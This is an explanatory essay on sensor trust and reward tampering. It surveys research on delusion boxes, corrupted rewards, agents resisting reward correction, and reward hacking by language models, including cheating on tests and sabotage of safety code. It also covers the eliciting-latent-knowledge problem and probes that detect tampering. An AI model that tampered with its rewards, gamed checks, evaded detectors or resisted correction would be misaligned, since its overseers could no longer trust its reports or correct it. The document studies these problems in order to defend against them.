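Arbital's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* describes a simple case. A teacher holds objects up to a webcam and labels each one "strawberry" or "not a strawberry", so that an AI can learn what to bring about. The AI receives only pixels, and at least two concepts fit the labels:

- One of the things that caused this image is a strawberry.
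- This image contains a certain pattern of pixels.

An agent that learns the first concept will fetch a strawberry, while one that learns the second may put a picture of a strawberry in front of the webcam.

The teacher could add photographs of strawberries and label them "not a strawberry". That would rule out the original pattern, but a narrower pattern that excludes flat, glossy images would again fit all the labels. More such examples make a successful fake harder to produce, but they don't make the concept refer to fruit. This is the distance problem from theories of content, except that the agent now acts on its answer.

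Arbital describes the problem as open. Even a toy solution would need an algorithm that could learn concepts about both its sense data and the causes of that data, and could fool its own senses, but still pursued only real strawberries.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, consider idealised agents that can control their own percepts. A "delusion box" stands between the agent and the rest of the environment, and the agent can program it. If the environment sends e, and d is the agent's program for the box, the agent receives the percept

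p = d(e)

At first, d leaves everything unchanged. The four agents all plan as AIXI does, but they value different things.

| Agent | What it values | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | the reward in each percept | yes, to get the highest reward at every step |
| Goal-seeking | percepts that count as reaching its goal, the sooner the better | yes, to get those percepts at once |
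| Prediction-seeking | correct predictions of its next percept | yes, to get a sequence that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | ruling out as many hypotheses about its environment as possible | not consistently |

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. The reinforcement-learning agent gives probability P to the box's existence, and expects an average reward of r if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Not using it is worth at most Pr + (1 − P), even if a world without a box would always pay the maximum of 1. The agent will therefore use the box by the time that

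P > 1/(2 − r)

For example, if the greenhouse program expects an average reward of 0.6 without the box, it will use the box by the time it is about 71% sure that the box exists.

The knowledge-seeking agent has no such reason. It chose the box's program, so it learns almost nothing from the output. The box would also block percepts that could rule out more hypotheses. But this agent would be a poor gardener, because it places no value on living plants and might learn more from a hard frost than from another mild night.

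Ring and Orseau also consider environments that can change the agent's code. They argue that, under some simplifying assumptions, the best reinforcement-learning agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to preserve its own code. The box already guarantees the agent's reward, so only a change to its code could reduce that reward. They offer informal arguments for these claims, not full proofs.

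### True reward and observed reward

A faulty sensor can mislead even an agent that has no delusion box. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) cites an agent that Amodei and Clark trained on a boat-racing game. The agent scored highly by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, but it lost every race.

Their model, the corrupt reward Markov decision process, gives each state s a true reward R(s) between 0 and 1. What the agent receives is

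observed reward in s = C(s, R(s))

The corruption function C leaves the reward unchanged wherever the sensor works. Regret is measured in true reward, which the agent may never observe.

If any true reward function and any corruption function are possible, every policy has a worst-case regret at least half as large as that of the worst policy. The proof resembles Kosoy's argument about traps:

1. Take any environment and construct its mirror image, in which a true reward of R becomes 1 − R. Adjust the corruption function so that the observed rewards stay the same.
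2. The agent gets the same percepts in both environments, so it acts in the same way.
3. If its true rewards over T steps add up to G in the first environment, they add up to T − G in the second.
4. Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals that any policy can earn in the first environment. The highest total in the second is then T − m.
5. The agent's regret is M − G in the first environment and (T − m) − (T − G) = G − m in the second. These add up to M − m, so at least one of them is half of M − m or more.

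Designers can usually rule out some kinds of corruption. Suppose the greenhouse program can keep the air cool, mild or humid. The gardener scores how well the plants do in each setting, and a radio sends the program the score for its current setting. In the humid setting, damp gets into the receiver and makes it report every score as 1.

| Setting | True reward | Observed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cool | 0.4 | 0.4 |
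| Mild | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Humid | 0.1 | 1 |

A program that maximises observed reward will choose the humid setting and get 0.7 less true reward a day than it would from the mild one. A more careful program might treat the observed reward only as evidence of the true reward. Suppose it assigns each setting a 10% chance of being faulty and assumes that the true reward in a faulty setting averages 0.5. It then estimates the true reward at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95 for humid and 0.77 for mild, so it also chooses humid.

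Everitt and colleagues prove that both kinds of agent can have nearly the worst possible average regret, even if at most two states are faulty and the agent can always leave any state. The program's only evidence about the humid setting comes from that setting, so the program has no other evidence to check it against.

Now suppose the radio sends the scores for all three settings, whichever one the program is using. Everitt and colleagues call this decoupled feedback.

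| Current setting | Score received for cool | Score received for mild | Score received for humid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cool | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Mild | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Humid | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the program knows that at most one setting is faulty, it can take a majority vote in each column. It then gets the correct scores of 0.4, 0.8 and 0.1, and chooses mild. In general, if at most q states are faulty, an agent can learn the true reward of any state it can observe from more than 2q states, or from one state it knows to be safe. If this holds for every state, and the agent can always get from any state to any other, its average regret shrinks to zero when it maximises its expected true reward.

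Agents can get decoupled feedback by watching an expert, reading stories about other situations or receiving occasional careful reviews from people. However, a vote among the resulting reports corrects only faults that depend on the agent's current state. If a gardener wrongly believes that her plants thrive in humid air, all the reports will repeat her mistake.

### Changing the reward function or its inputs

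The damp receiver was an accident. An agent may also tamper with a sensor, by changing it or its channel so that the reading no longer depends on the measured quantity in the intended way. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish this from tampering with the function that turns readings into rewards. Their diagrams use arrows to connect causes to the things they can affect. In simplified form, an agent can increase its reward through three chains:

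- Doing the task: action → state of the world → reward
- Tampering with the reward function: action → reward function → reward
- Tampering with the inputs: action → relation between world and observation → observation → reward

In the greenhouse, the reward function might be software that scores camera images of the plants. An agent that alters the software tampers with the function, while an agent that makes the camera show misleading images, such as the picture of a strawberry, tampers with the inputs.

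The diagrams help designers rule out incentives. If no chain of arrows leads from an agent's actions through some object to its reward, the agent can't increase its reward by influencing that object. Finding such a chain doesn't prove that the agent can, because an arrow means only that one thing can affect another.

We can't identify tampering from physical causes alone, however. The webcam in the strawberry case still correctly shows whatever is in front of it. Only the relation between its images and strawberries has changed. To call this tampering, we have to know that the images were meant to be evidence of strawberries, just as we had to know the greenhouse program's purpose to say what HOT was about.

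One remedy for function tampering is to have the agent evaluate every plan with its current reward function, even for times when the function may have changed. Replacing the function then no longer makes a plan look better. But the agent might still resist a correction, because a corrected agent would stop pursuing its current goal.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that pushes objects into a goal area. Its designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The agent can either change the function or visit a user who will correct it. The table shows what the best agent of each kind would do.

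| How the agent evaluates plans | What it does about the reward function | What it collects |
|---|---|---|
| By the reward it will receive | changes it to reward both objects | rocks and diamonds |
| By its current function, allowing for changes in its later choices | avoids the user | rocks |
| By its current function, ignoring such changes | neither avoids the user nor alters the function itself | diamonds |
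| By the intended function, with the user's correction as evidence | visits the user as soon as possible | diamonds |

The agent in the third row resembles a safely interruptible agent, because it plans as if nobody will intervene. The agent in the last row can prepare for a correction, but its designers must specify how corrections relate to the intended function. The agent can't learn that relation from experience, because it never observes the intended reward. It might also seek information in unwelcome ways, such as interrogating the user.

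### Valuing the strawberry in the model

An agent's current reward function may score a convincing picture of a strawberry as highly as a real one, so input tampering needs a different remedy. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) proposes that an agent should calculate utility from its model of the world and not directly from its percepts. He compares this to his concern for his dogs, which he can't see or hear but believes are resting in the kitchen. He cares about how they are, not about what he sees, and a film would change what he sees without changing his beliefs about them.

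The agent first finds the most probable model q of its environment, given its history h. It then averages utility over the hidden states z that the model considers possible:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) u(h, z)

Suppose the strawberry agent is choosing between two plans.

| Plan | Chance of a strawberry image | Chance of a strawberry, according to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Pick a strawberry | 0.9 | 0.9 |
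| Hold up a picture | 1 | 0 |

If the agent values the image, it will hold up the picture. If it values the strawberry in its model, it will pick one, because the model includes the cause of the image.

But the designers must write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. They need a description of strawberries that will match the right part of that model, and finding one is the ontology identification problem again. Hibbard acknowledges that the description may match nothing. He supports his proposal with two worked examples but gives no general proof.

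A change in how the agent stores its beliefs causes another problem. Everitt and colleagues point out that (0.9, 0.1) might mean "90% sure of state 1" in one model and "90% sure of state 2" in the model that replaces it. A fixed reward function that reads these numbers would encourage the opposite behaviour after the change. If the agent anticipates this, it may have a reason to stop its model from improving.

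*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a less direct failure, in which an agent that is still learning its utility function biases the evidence towards a function that is easier to satisfy. For example, if the greenhouse program is unsure whether the gardener wants tomatoes or moss, it may look for evidence that she wants moss, because moss is easier to grow.

### Asking about a different action

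*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) applies decoupled feedback to actions. A supervisor scores how good an action is, including its long-term consequences. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It takes one, asks the supervisor to score the other, and learns only from that score.

Suppose the greenhouse program chooses between WORK, which the supervisor scores at 1, and TAMPER, which she scores at 0. Choosing TAMPER adds 10 to the next score the program receives. The program currently chooses each action half the time.

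| Action | Average score when the program asks about the action it takes | Average score with decoupled approval |
|---|---|---|
| WORK | 1 | 6 |
| TAMPER | 10 | 5 |

With decoupled approval, the extra 10 is added half the time, whichever action the program queries, so it raises both averages by 5. WORK's average is still 1 higher, so the program learns to prefer WORK. Uesato and colleagues prove that decoupled approval works whenever tampering adds the same amount to the score for every action.

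They tested the method in a simulated three-dimensional world where the agent had to collect apples and its feedback was stored in movable blocks. An episode counted as tampering if the feedback the agent received ever differed from the true feedback by more than a fixed threshold.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
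| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback that the agent couldn't affect | 6% | 14.8 |

Approval alone helped a lot. These agents learn to choose the action with the best immediate score, so they don't prepare opportunities to tamper later. The last row suggests that a rate of 6% mostly reflects accidental contact with the blocks. The detector performed very well on a standard agent that hadn't trained against it, but the agent that had trained against it eventually tampered without triggering it in 46% of episodes.

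The method still requires accurate approval. In the experiment, a network trained on the true reward supplied that approval, but a human supervisor would have to judge the long-term effects of actions the agent might never take. The proof fails if an action can raise its own score more than the scores of other actions. Uesato and colleagues suspect the method can tolerate some tampering of this kind, but they haven't proved it.

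### Can a reward reveal what it refers to?

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that the strawberry ambiguity affects rewards in general. People send an agent a high reward to indicate that something about the world is satisfactory, and the agent has to work out what that is. It may conclude that the sending of the reward itself satisfied them, and no observation can refute this.

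In the greenhouse, the two hypotheses might be "the goal is healthy plants" and "the goal is a high number from the gateway". If a fault sends a high reward while the plants are dying, the first hypothesis loses support, but the second can't lose support this way because every reward the program receives is a number from the gateway.

Cohen and colleagues infer that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably take control of its reward if it could. Their argument relies on several assumptions:

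- The agent can form hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person can, so it will consider the one about the message.
- It plans rationally under uncertainty, including about when to experiment.
- It has no strong initial bias towards the hypothesis that its designers intended.
- It can test the hypotheses against each other at little cost.
- Its possible actions are varied enough to include some way of controlling the reward, and it can overcome people who try to stop it.

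The third assumption may fail if designers can give an agent a suitable bias, though they would first need a way to specify the intended hypothesis. The last assumption fails for a program that can only switch a heater on and off.

Alex Turner's *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) disputes a more basic assumption of Cohen and colleagues, that reward is information about a goal the agent is trying to achieve. In many training methods, reward only strengthens whatever internal processes led to the action. If the greenhouse program gets a reward whenever it heats cold air, it becomes more likely to heat cold air. It may never represent the reward, let alone pursue it. And if it never tampers during training, training can't reinforce tampering.

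Turner's objection seems right about what follows from using reward in training. Results from Uesato and colleagues support it. Two versions of decoupled Q-learning used the same feedback but differed in one correction to the update rule, and they learned to tamper at different rates. So we can't tell from an agent's feedback alone what it will pursue. But an agent like AIXI chooses its actions to maximise predicted reward, so the objection doesn't apply to it.

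An agent that doesn't value reward might still tamper with it. Turner's post includes a remark by Quintin Pope that an AI would probably want control of the reward button to prevent changes to its values. Training can also reinforce tampering directly if the agent happens to discover it, as the standard agents in the apple experiment did.

### Reward hacking in language models

Reward hacking is when a system gets a high score in a way that its designers didn't intend. This includes both tampering and exploiting a badly written scoring rule. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's model o3 cheated in 39 of 128 attempts (30%) at one set of research engineering tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 attempts (0.7%) at a broader set. METR thought the difference was mainly because o3 could see the whole scoring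 function in the first set.

METR also asked o3 ten times whether this kind of behaviour matched what users wanted, and it answered no every time. So the cheating probably didn't come from misunderstanding the goal, as it would in an agent that couldn't tell a message from what the message refers to.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) designed *ImpossibleBench* to measure how often models cheat. They altered the automatic checks on programming tasks to contradict the written instructions, so a model can pass only by violating the instructions. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one version.

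We can't infer what the models value from these rates. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic provide better evidence in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a model documents about reward hacking and then trained it on programming tasks where cheating was possible. It learned to cheat, and in a separate test it also tried to sabotage code for safety research 12% of the time. Another model, whose training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, also learned to cheat but misbehaved much less in other situations. Both models had learned to earn reward by cheating, so the difference supports Turner's view that reward alone doesn't determine what a model learns to pursue.

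Cheating also makes it hard to measure what a model can do. METR defines a model's time horizon as how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. METR didn't consider these figures robust.

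A model's measured success rate depends on how we score cheating. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a task, and succeeds without cheating in 40, cheats in 40 and fails in 20. Its success rate is 40% if we count cheating as failure, 67% if we leave those attempts out, and 80% if we count them as successes, as an evaluator who saw only the final scores would.

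## What can justify trust in a sensor?

A gardener can't find out whether her only thermometer works by reading it every hour for a year, unless she has something to compare the readings with. Similarly, an evaluator who sees only final scores can't discover cheating by collecting more of them.

### Checking a gauge against itself

The philosopher Jonathan Vogel published a well-known example in 2000, and Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, sets out its steps. Roxanne's car has a working fuel gauge, but she has no evidence about whether it works. Each day she looks at it and reasons like this:

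1. The gauge reads "full".
2. The tank is full.
3. So the gauge is right today.

On other days the gauge reads "half full" or "empty", and each time she concludes that it is right. After many days she infers that the gauge is reliable. The greenhouse program could do the same by comparing HOT with the latest digit. The two would match every time, even if the gateway were stuck at 1.

Philosophers call this bootstrapping. It seems clear that Roxanne has gained no reason to trust the gauge, but it is hard to say where she goes wrong. Vogel was criticising reliabilism, which in its simplest form says that a belief is justified if and only if a reliable process produced it. On this view, Roxanne's first two beliefs are justified because her eyesight and her gauge are both reliable, and the third follows from them. The step from many days to a general rule can't be the only problem, because if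 she already knew that the gauge was either always right or always wrong, a single reading would be enough for her to conclude that it was always right.

In *Bootstrapping*, the philosopher Stewart Cohen extends the problem to ordinary perception. Suppose that when a table looks red to me, I am justified in believing that it is red, even if I have no reason to think my colour vision is reliable. I could then test my colour vision by looking at coloured objects, noting how each one looks, and marking myself correct every time. Cohen argues that any theory has this problem if it lets a source justify beliefs before we have any reason to think the source reliable.

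### Pryor and Wright

James Pryor defends a theory of this kind, which he calls dogmatism. According to Moretti's summary in *The dogmatist, Moore's proof and transmission failure*, an experience as if something is so gives you immediate justification for believing it, unless you have evidence to the contrary. If a table looks red but you learn that a red lamp is shining on it, you lose your justification for believing it is red. You don't first have to show that your eyes work, which would be hard to do without relying on them.

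Much of the debate concerns G. E. Moore's 1939 proof of an external world. *Reflections on Moore's 'Proof'* (McBride 2017) discusses a version in which Moore reasons that he has hands, and that if he has hands, an external world exists, so an external world exists. Pryor thinks this reasoning can justify its conclusion, although it won't persuade anyone who already doubts that conclusion.

Crispin Wright disagrees. *The Perils of Dogmatism* (Wright 2007) contrasts Pryor's diagnosis with one on which an experience of hands supports "I have hands" only for somebody who already has a warrant to believe in an external world, so the proof can't supply that warrant. The same diagnosis fits Roxanne. The gauge supports "the tank is full" only if she already has a warrant to trust it, so she gains nothing by deducing that the gauge was right.

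Wright then has to explain where the earlier warrant comes from. In *Warrant for Nothing (and Foundations for Free)?* (2004), he argues that we are entitled to some assumptions without evidence. Roughly, we may accept an assumption that our inquiry needs if we have no sufficient reason to doubt it and could justify it only by relying on assumptions that are no more secure. "My senses generally work" may qualify, but the gardener's assumption that her thermometer works doesn't, because she can test it in melting ice, where it should read 0 °C.

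The greenhouse program has no such test, since everything it learns comes through the gateway. It may be entitled to trust the gateway because it has no way to check what the gateway reports, but that gives the gardener no reason to rely on the program.

Neither reply has settled the debate. Wright's *Frictional Coherentism* (2011) notes that easy knowledge of this kind is a problem for both reliabilism and dogmatism, while McBride argues that Wright's own position has no advantage over dogmatism. Cohen thinks some of our justification for trusting perception doesn't come from experience. James Van Cleve argues that any theory strict enough to rule out bootstrapping leads to scepticism.

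The dispute matters less for instruments than for eyesight. Even if Pryor is right, seeing "31" on a display immediately justifies only the belief that the display shows 31. To conclude that the air is 31 °C, the gardener also needs a reason to think the display depends on the air's temperature.

### A test that could have failed

Titelbaum identifies one thing that is wrong with Roxanne's method: it could never have counted against the gauge. He calls this a no-lose investigation. It has three features, where p is the claim under investigation:

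- The investigator starts without justification for p.
- She knows in advance that the investigation won't justify her in rejecting p.
- She knows in advance that if p is true, the investigation will justify her in believing it.

He illustrates it with a king who has heard that a visiting jester is a great seducer. The king orders the jester to describe his conquests, truthfully if he has any and with convincing inventions if not. Every story the jester tells happens to be true, but the king still has no reason to believe the rumour, because he would have heard similar stories even if it were false. Similarly, a gateway that sends "status: OK" whether or not it is working gives the gardener no reason to trust it.

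Probabilities lead to the same conclusion. Suppose the gardener thinks her thermometer is equally likely to be right 90% of the time or to produce 1s and 0s at random. The air is hot on half of all days, and we treat the days as independent. She also owns a hand-held thermometer that she knows is right 90% of the time. If both thermometers work, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the probability that they agree is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.

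| Result | Probability if the thermometer works | Probability if it is random | Odds that it works after ten such results |
|---|---|---|---|
| It gives a 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 to 1 |
| HOT matches its digit | 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 |
| It agrees with the hand-held thermometer | 0.82 | 0.5 | about 141 to 1 |

Only the comparison in the last row could have counted against the sensor. Each disagreement would have multiplied the odds by 0.18/0.5 = 0.36. For the same reason, a dipstick is a better check on a fuel gauge than the gauge itself.

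The comparison depends on the gardener's earlier reasons for trusting the hand-held thermometer. If the hand-held thermometer gave random digits, the two would agree half the time whether or not the other one worked. She can check it against something else, but eventually she must rely on an instrument or a sense that she hasn't checked.

### More thermometers

*Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus* (Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque) describes how an agent should treat a sensor whose errors it understands. If a robot's sensor reads 3.1 metres, the robot should become more confident, but not certain, that the wall is 3.1 metres away. To get a reliable measurement, it may have to take several readings or use additional sensors.

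This works if the errors are independent. If three thermometers are each wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong when exactly two are wrong or all three are:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

The majority is therefore wrong only 2.8% of the time. Now suppose all three readings pass through one gateway, which an attacker controls 5% of the time and then uses to falsify every reading. The majority is wrong whenever the attacker is in control, and 2.8% of the rest of the time:

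0.05 + 0.95 × 0.028 = 0.077

The table shows what happens as the gardener adds thermometers. In the last column, each thermometer has its own gateway, and attackers control each gateway 5% of the time, independently of the others.

| Thermometers | Majority wrong, no attacks | Majority wrong, one shared gateway | Majority wrong, separate gateways |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 7.7% | 5.7% |
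| 5 | 0.9% | 5.8% | 2.4% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 5.03% | 0.2% |

When the thermometers share a gateway, adding more of them can't bring the error below 5%. Engineers call a fault like this a common-cause failure. It can also happen without an attacker, for example if the sun shines on all the thermometers at once or if one factory calibrated them all wrongly.

Agreement between the sensors can also make the gardener too confident. When three thermometers agree, they are wrong 0.14% of the time without attacks, but 6.9% of the time with the shared gateway, because falsified readings always agree. A gardener who overlooks the gateway will underestimate her chance of error by a factor of about 50. A different kind of instrument, such as a camera that shows frost on the leaves, may help more than another thermometer of the same make.

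### How many falsified sensors can an agent tolerate?

A majority vote requires every sensor to measure the same thing. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) studies the general case, in which sensors may measure different parts of a system that changes over time. An attacker falsifies the readings of up to q sensors in any way, by attacking either the sensors or the links that carry their readings. The agent doesn't know which sensors are affected, but they are the same sensors throughout.

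They assume that the system follows known linear equations and that sensors the attacker leaves alone are exact. The agent can then always recover the true state if and only if the state remains observable after we remove any 2q sensors. "Observable" means that the readings over time are enough to work out the state. In symbols, if z is the difference between two possible states, and N(z) is the number of sensors whose readings would ever differ between them, the condition is

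N(z) > 2q for every z other than 0

The number is 2q rather than q because an attacker can make the two halves of the evidence balance:

1. Suppose only 2q sensors could ever distinguish state A from state B, and the true state is A.
2. The attacker makes q of these sensors read as they would in B. The other q still read as they would in A.
3. If the true state had been B, the attacker could have falsified the other q sensors and produced exactly the same readings.
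4. No program can therefore tell A from B, whatever method it uses.

An agent can never correct for attacks on half or more of its sensors. With two thermometers, for example, the gardener may notice that one is giving false readings but can't tell which. In almost all systems of this kind, the agent can correct for attacks on any number of sensors below half, so an agent with 11 sensors can correct for attacks on 5.

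Knowing how a system changes over time can make up for missing sensors. Suppose the greenhouse has two air thermometers and one in the soil, and each hour the soil's temperature moves a tenth of the way towards the air's. The air thermometers now read 25 °C and 5 °C. The soil thermometer reads 20.0 °C now and 20.5 °C an hour later. The air must have been at 10 × 20.5 − 9 × 20.0 = 25 °C, so the second air thermometer is wrong. If the soil were so deep that the air didn't affect its temperature, the soil thermometer couldn't show which air thermometer was wrong.

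That calculation is sensitive to noise. An error of 0.1 degrees in each soil reading could shift the inferred air temperature by as much as 1.9 degrees. *Secure State Estimation* (2015) extends the analysis to noisy systems.

The best general method looks for the smallest set of false sensors that would explain all the readings. This search is NP-hard, so nobody expects a method that is fast in every case. Fawzi and colleagues also give a faster method that works under a stricter condition. Both methods require the limit q to be correct. If all the readings pass through one gateway, an attacker who controls it can falsify them all, and the guarantee no longer applies.

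### Secret signals in the heater

An attacker who has recorded a week of normal readings can play them back while the greenhouse freezes. Stuxnet, malware that sabotaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium-enrichment plant, hid the damage this way. Replayed readings are hard to distinguish from live ones because they were real when recorded.

In 2009, Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed a defence against replayed sensor readings, now called physical watermarking. The controller adds a small, secret random signal to its commands and looks for the signal's effect in the readings. An old recording can't contain that effect, because the controller has only just chosen the signal.

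For example, suppose the gateway passes on the temperature in degrees instead of a single digit. Each hour the program runs the heater slightly above or below the planned power, choosing at random with equal probability. This raises or lowers the reading by 0.5 degrees, but draughts and passing clouds also move it at random, with a standard deviation of 1 degree, so a single hour is weak evidence of whether the readings are live. The program therefore takes each hour's difference from the expected reading, reverses its sign if the heater was on the lower setting, and averages the results. The average should be near 0.5 if the readings are live and near 0 if they are a recording. The table shows how often the program is wrong if it raises the alarm whenever the average is below 0.25.

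| Hours of testing | False alarms with live readings | Recordings that escape detection |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11% | 13% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| 400 | less than 0.001% | less than 0.001% |

A stronger signal would give an answer sooner but disturb the plants more. Four days is also a long time to wait in a frosty week.

The method fails if the attacker can read the commands. In the greenhouse, the commands pass through the same gateway as the readings, so an attacker at the gateway could calculate the effect of each change in power and add it to the recording. To prevent this, the program would have to encrypt its commands or send them to the heater by another route.

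Watermarking also misses some faults that no attacker caused. If sunlight adds 8 degrees to the thermometer's reading, the heater's small changes will still appear in it. The test shows that the reading depends on the heater, but not that it is correct.

### What a signature proves

Cryptography offers a different protection. The manufacturer can put a secret key inside the thermometer, which uses it to sign each reading. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can feasibly produce a valid one without the secret key. To prevent replays, the program sends a new random number with each request, and the thermometer signs that number along with the reading.

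In remote attestation, the device also signs a digital fingerprint of the software it is running, so that the program can detect altered software. If the keys are safe and the hardware works, the program learns that

- this particular device sent the reading,
- nobody changed the reading on the way,
- the device signed it after the program asked for it, and
- the device was running the expected software.

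A gateway stuck at 1 can't pass this test, because it can't produce the signatures. It can still block messages, so the program needs a safe response when no reading arrives.

Attestation protects a reading on its way from the sensor to the program, but it doesn't establish what was happening around the device. A thermometer in the sun will put a valid signature on a reading that differs from the air temperature, and a camera that signs its images will sign an image of a photograph held in front of the lens.

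### Asking an AI whether the diamond is safe

Sometimes an AI system understands its sensors better than the people who rely on them. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault and can predict what the vault's camera will show after any plan. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera. The owners see only a diamond, but the AI may know about the photograph, since it needs to understand the thief's actions to predict the image.

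The AI's developers want to train it to answer the question "Is the diamond in the vault?" They can show it situations in which they know the answer and reward it for being right. But the AI could learn at least two ways of answering.

| Situation | Reports what it believes | Predicts what a person would believe |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in place, camera working | yes | yes |
| Diamond gone, camera shows an empty stand | no | no |
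| Diamond gone, photograph in front of the camera | no | yes |

As with the strawberry labels, the rewards can't favour the honest answer if the third situation never occurs in training, or if it fools the owners when it does. Adding cameras doesn't solve the problem, because the AI could learn to predict what a person would conclude from all of them.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues prove a theorem about this problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026). They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is what the agent considers most probable. In one of their examples, an AI answers questions about the weather and learns that a station's wind gauge has jammed at "no wind". If its developers check its answers against another station, the best policy is to ignore the gauge and estimate the wind from other measurements, but if they check against the jammed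 gauge, the best policy is to say "no wind".

Their results cover agents that choose the best policy under every change to the environment. With enough information, such an agent's honest answers are also truthful. Two further results show why rewarding correct answers is still not sufficient.

- If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every such agent ends up giving the evaluator's answers instead of its own.
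- If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that has no preference among equally capable agents may produce either kind.

Suppose the vault's owners ask 1,000 training questions and are wrong about 20 of them, always because of a photograph. An honest AI scores 980, and one that predicts the owners' beliefs scores 1,000. If the owners leave out those 20 questions, both kinds of AI get a perfect score, and the owners can't tell from the scores which kind they have.

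The second result is that training may produce the wrong kind of agent, not that it probably will. Real training methods favour some solutions over others and may favour honest ones, but nobody can confirm this from the training scores. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the people and the agent describe the world with the same variables. Without that assumption, it may be unclear what an honest answer would be. Their theorem covers only methods that judge an agent by its behaviour, so it doesn't rule out methods that also examine its internal states.

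### Detecting tampering from inside a model

The research organisation Redwood Research built an early test of such methods, described in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023). The test turns the vault into short computer programs. Each program starts with a diamond in a list, then runs some code for a "protector" and some for a "robber". Three measurements then check whether the brightest object shines like a diamond, whether the hardest is as hard as one, and whether the printed contents include the word "Diamond". In one case, the protector's code alters the brightness and text measurements, and the robber then removes the diamond but leaves an equally hard rock, so all three measurements wrongly indicate a diamond.

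The researchers divided the programs into two sets. In the trusted set, the measurements were always right. The untrusted set had no labels for which measurements were right, and about 10% of its training programs passed all three measurements without containing a diamond. The researchers first trained a language model to predict the measurements, then tried to turn it into a detector that could distinguish real diamonds from fakes.

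They scored each detector by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen real case above a randomly chosen fake one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. One of the more successful methods used cases where the measurements disagreed. If the shine and hardness indicate a diamond but the printed contents don't, somebody may have tried to fake the measurements and failed. They trained a simple classifier, or probe, to recognise the model's internal states in such cases, hoping it would also recognise successful fakes.

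| Dataset | What the detector had to find | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | whether the diamond was there | four methods beat the simple baselines |
| Generated stories | whether an AI in the story really made its profit target | probing for disagreement did best, but was far from perfect |
| Text properties | whether a text met a hidden condition | probing for disagreement beat the baselines |
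| Function correctness | whether code that passed its tests was correct | no method came close to a detector trained on the true answers |

These problems were artificial because researchers wrote the tampering by hand and no AI was trying to escape detection. The last two datasets also contained no failed attempts that left strong evidence of tampering. A detector that learns from failed attempts may not work when they are rare.

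A more recent paper, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), tests how well probes detect lies told by a much larger language model, Meta's Llama-3.3 70B. Its experiments vary how many of the model's hidden layers (the internal stages of its calculation) each probe has access to and how many transcripts the probe is trained on.

| What the probe can see | Transcripts | AUROC |
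|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | 3,000 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 100 | 0.92 |
| One hidden layer | 3,000 | 0.98 |

Access to one layer was worth more than 30 times as much data. Each further layer added 0.01 or less, and making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. These results support the idea that a model's internal states can reveal information that its answers don't.

However, these figures come from testing each probe on the type of lie it was trained on, and people had to know which statements were lies to train it. The owners of the vault have no such labels for the fakes that fool them. If lies were rare, even a very good probe would raise many false alarms for each lie it caught. A probe with an AUROC of 0.98 might catch 90% of lies while wrongly flagging 5% of honest answers. If 1 answer in 1,000 is a lie, it would flag about 51 of every 1,000 answers, and on average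 only about one of those would be a lie.

### Conditions for a trusted sensor

A sensor can be trusted when the agent or its designer is justified in treating its readings as evidence about the measured quantity. The number of checks needed depends on which faults are plausible and how much harm a false reading could do. For a hobby greenhouse, it may be enough to keep the thermometer in the shade and occasionally test it in melting ice, while the designers of a power station have to allow for attackers.

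| Condition | Failure that it excludes | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
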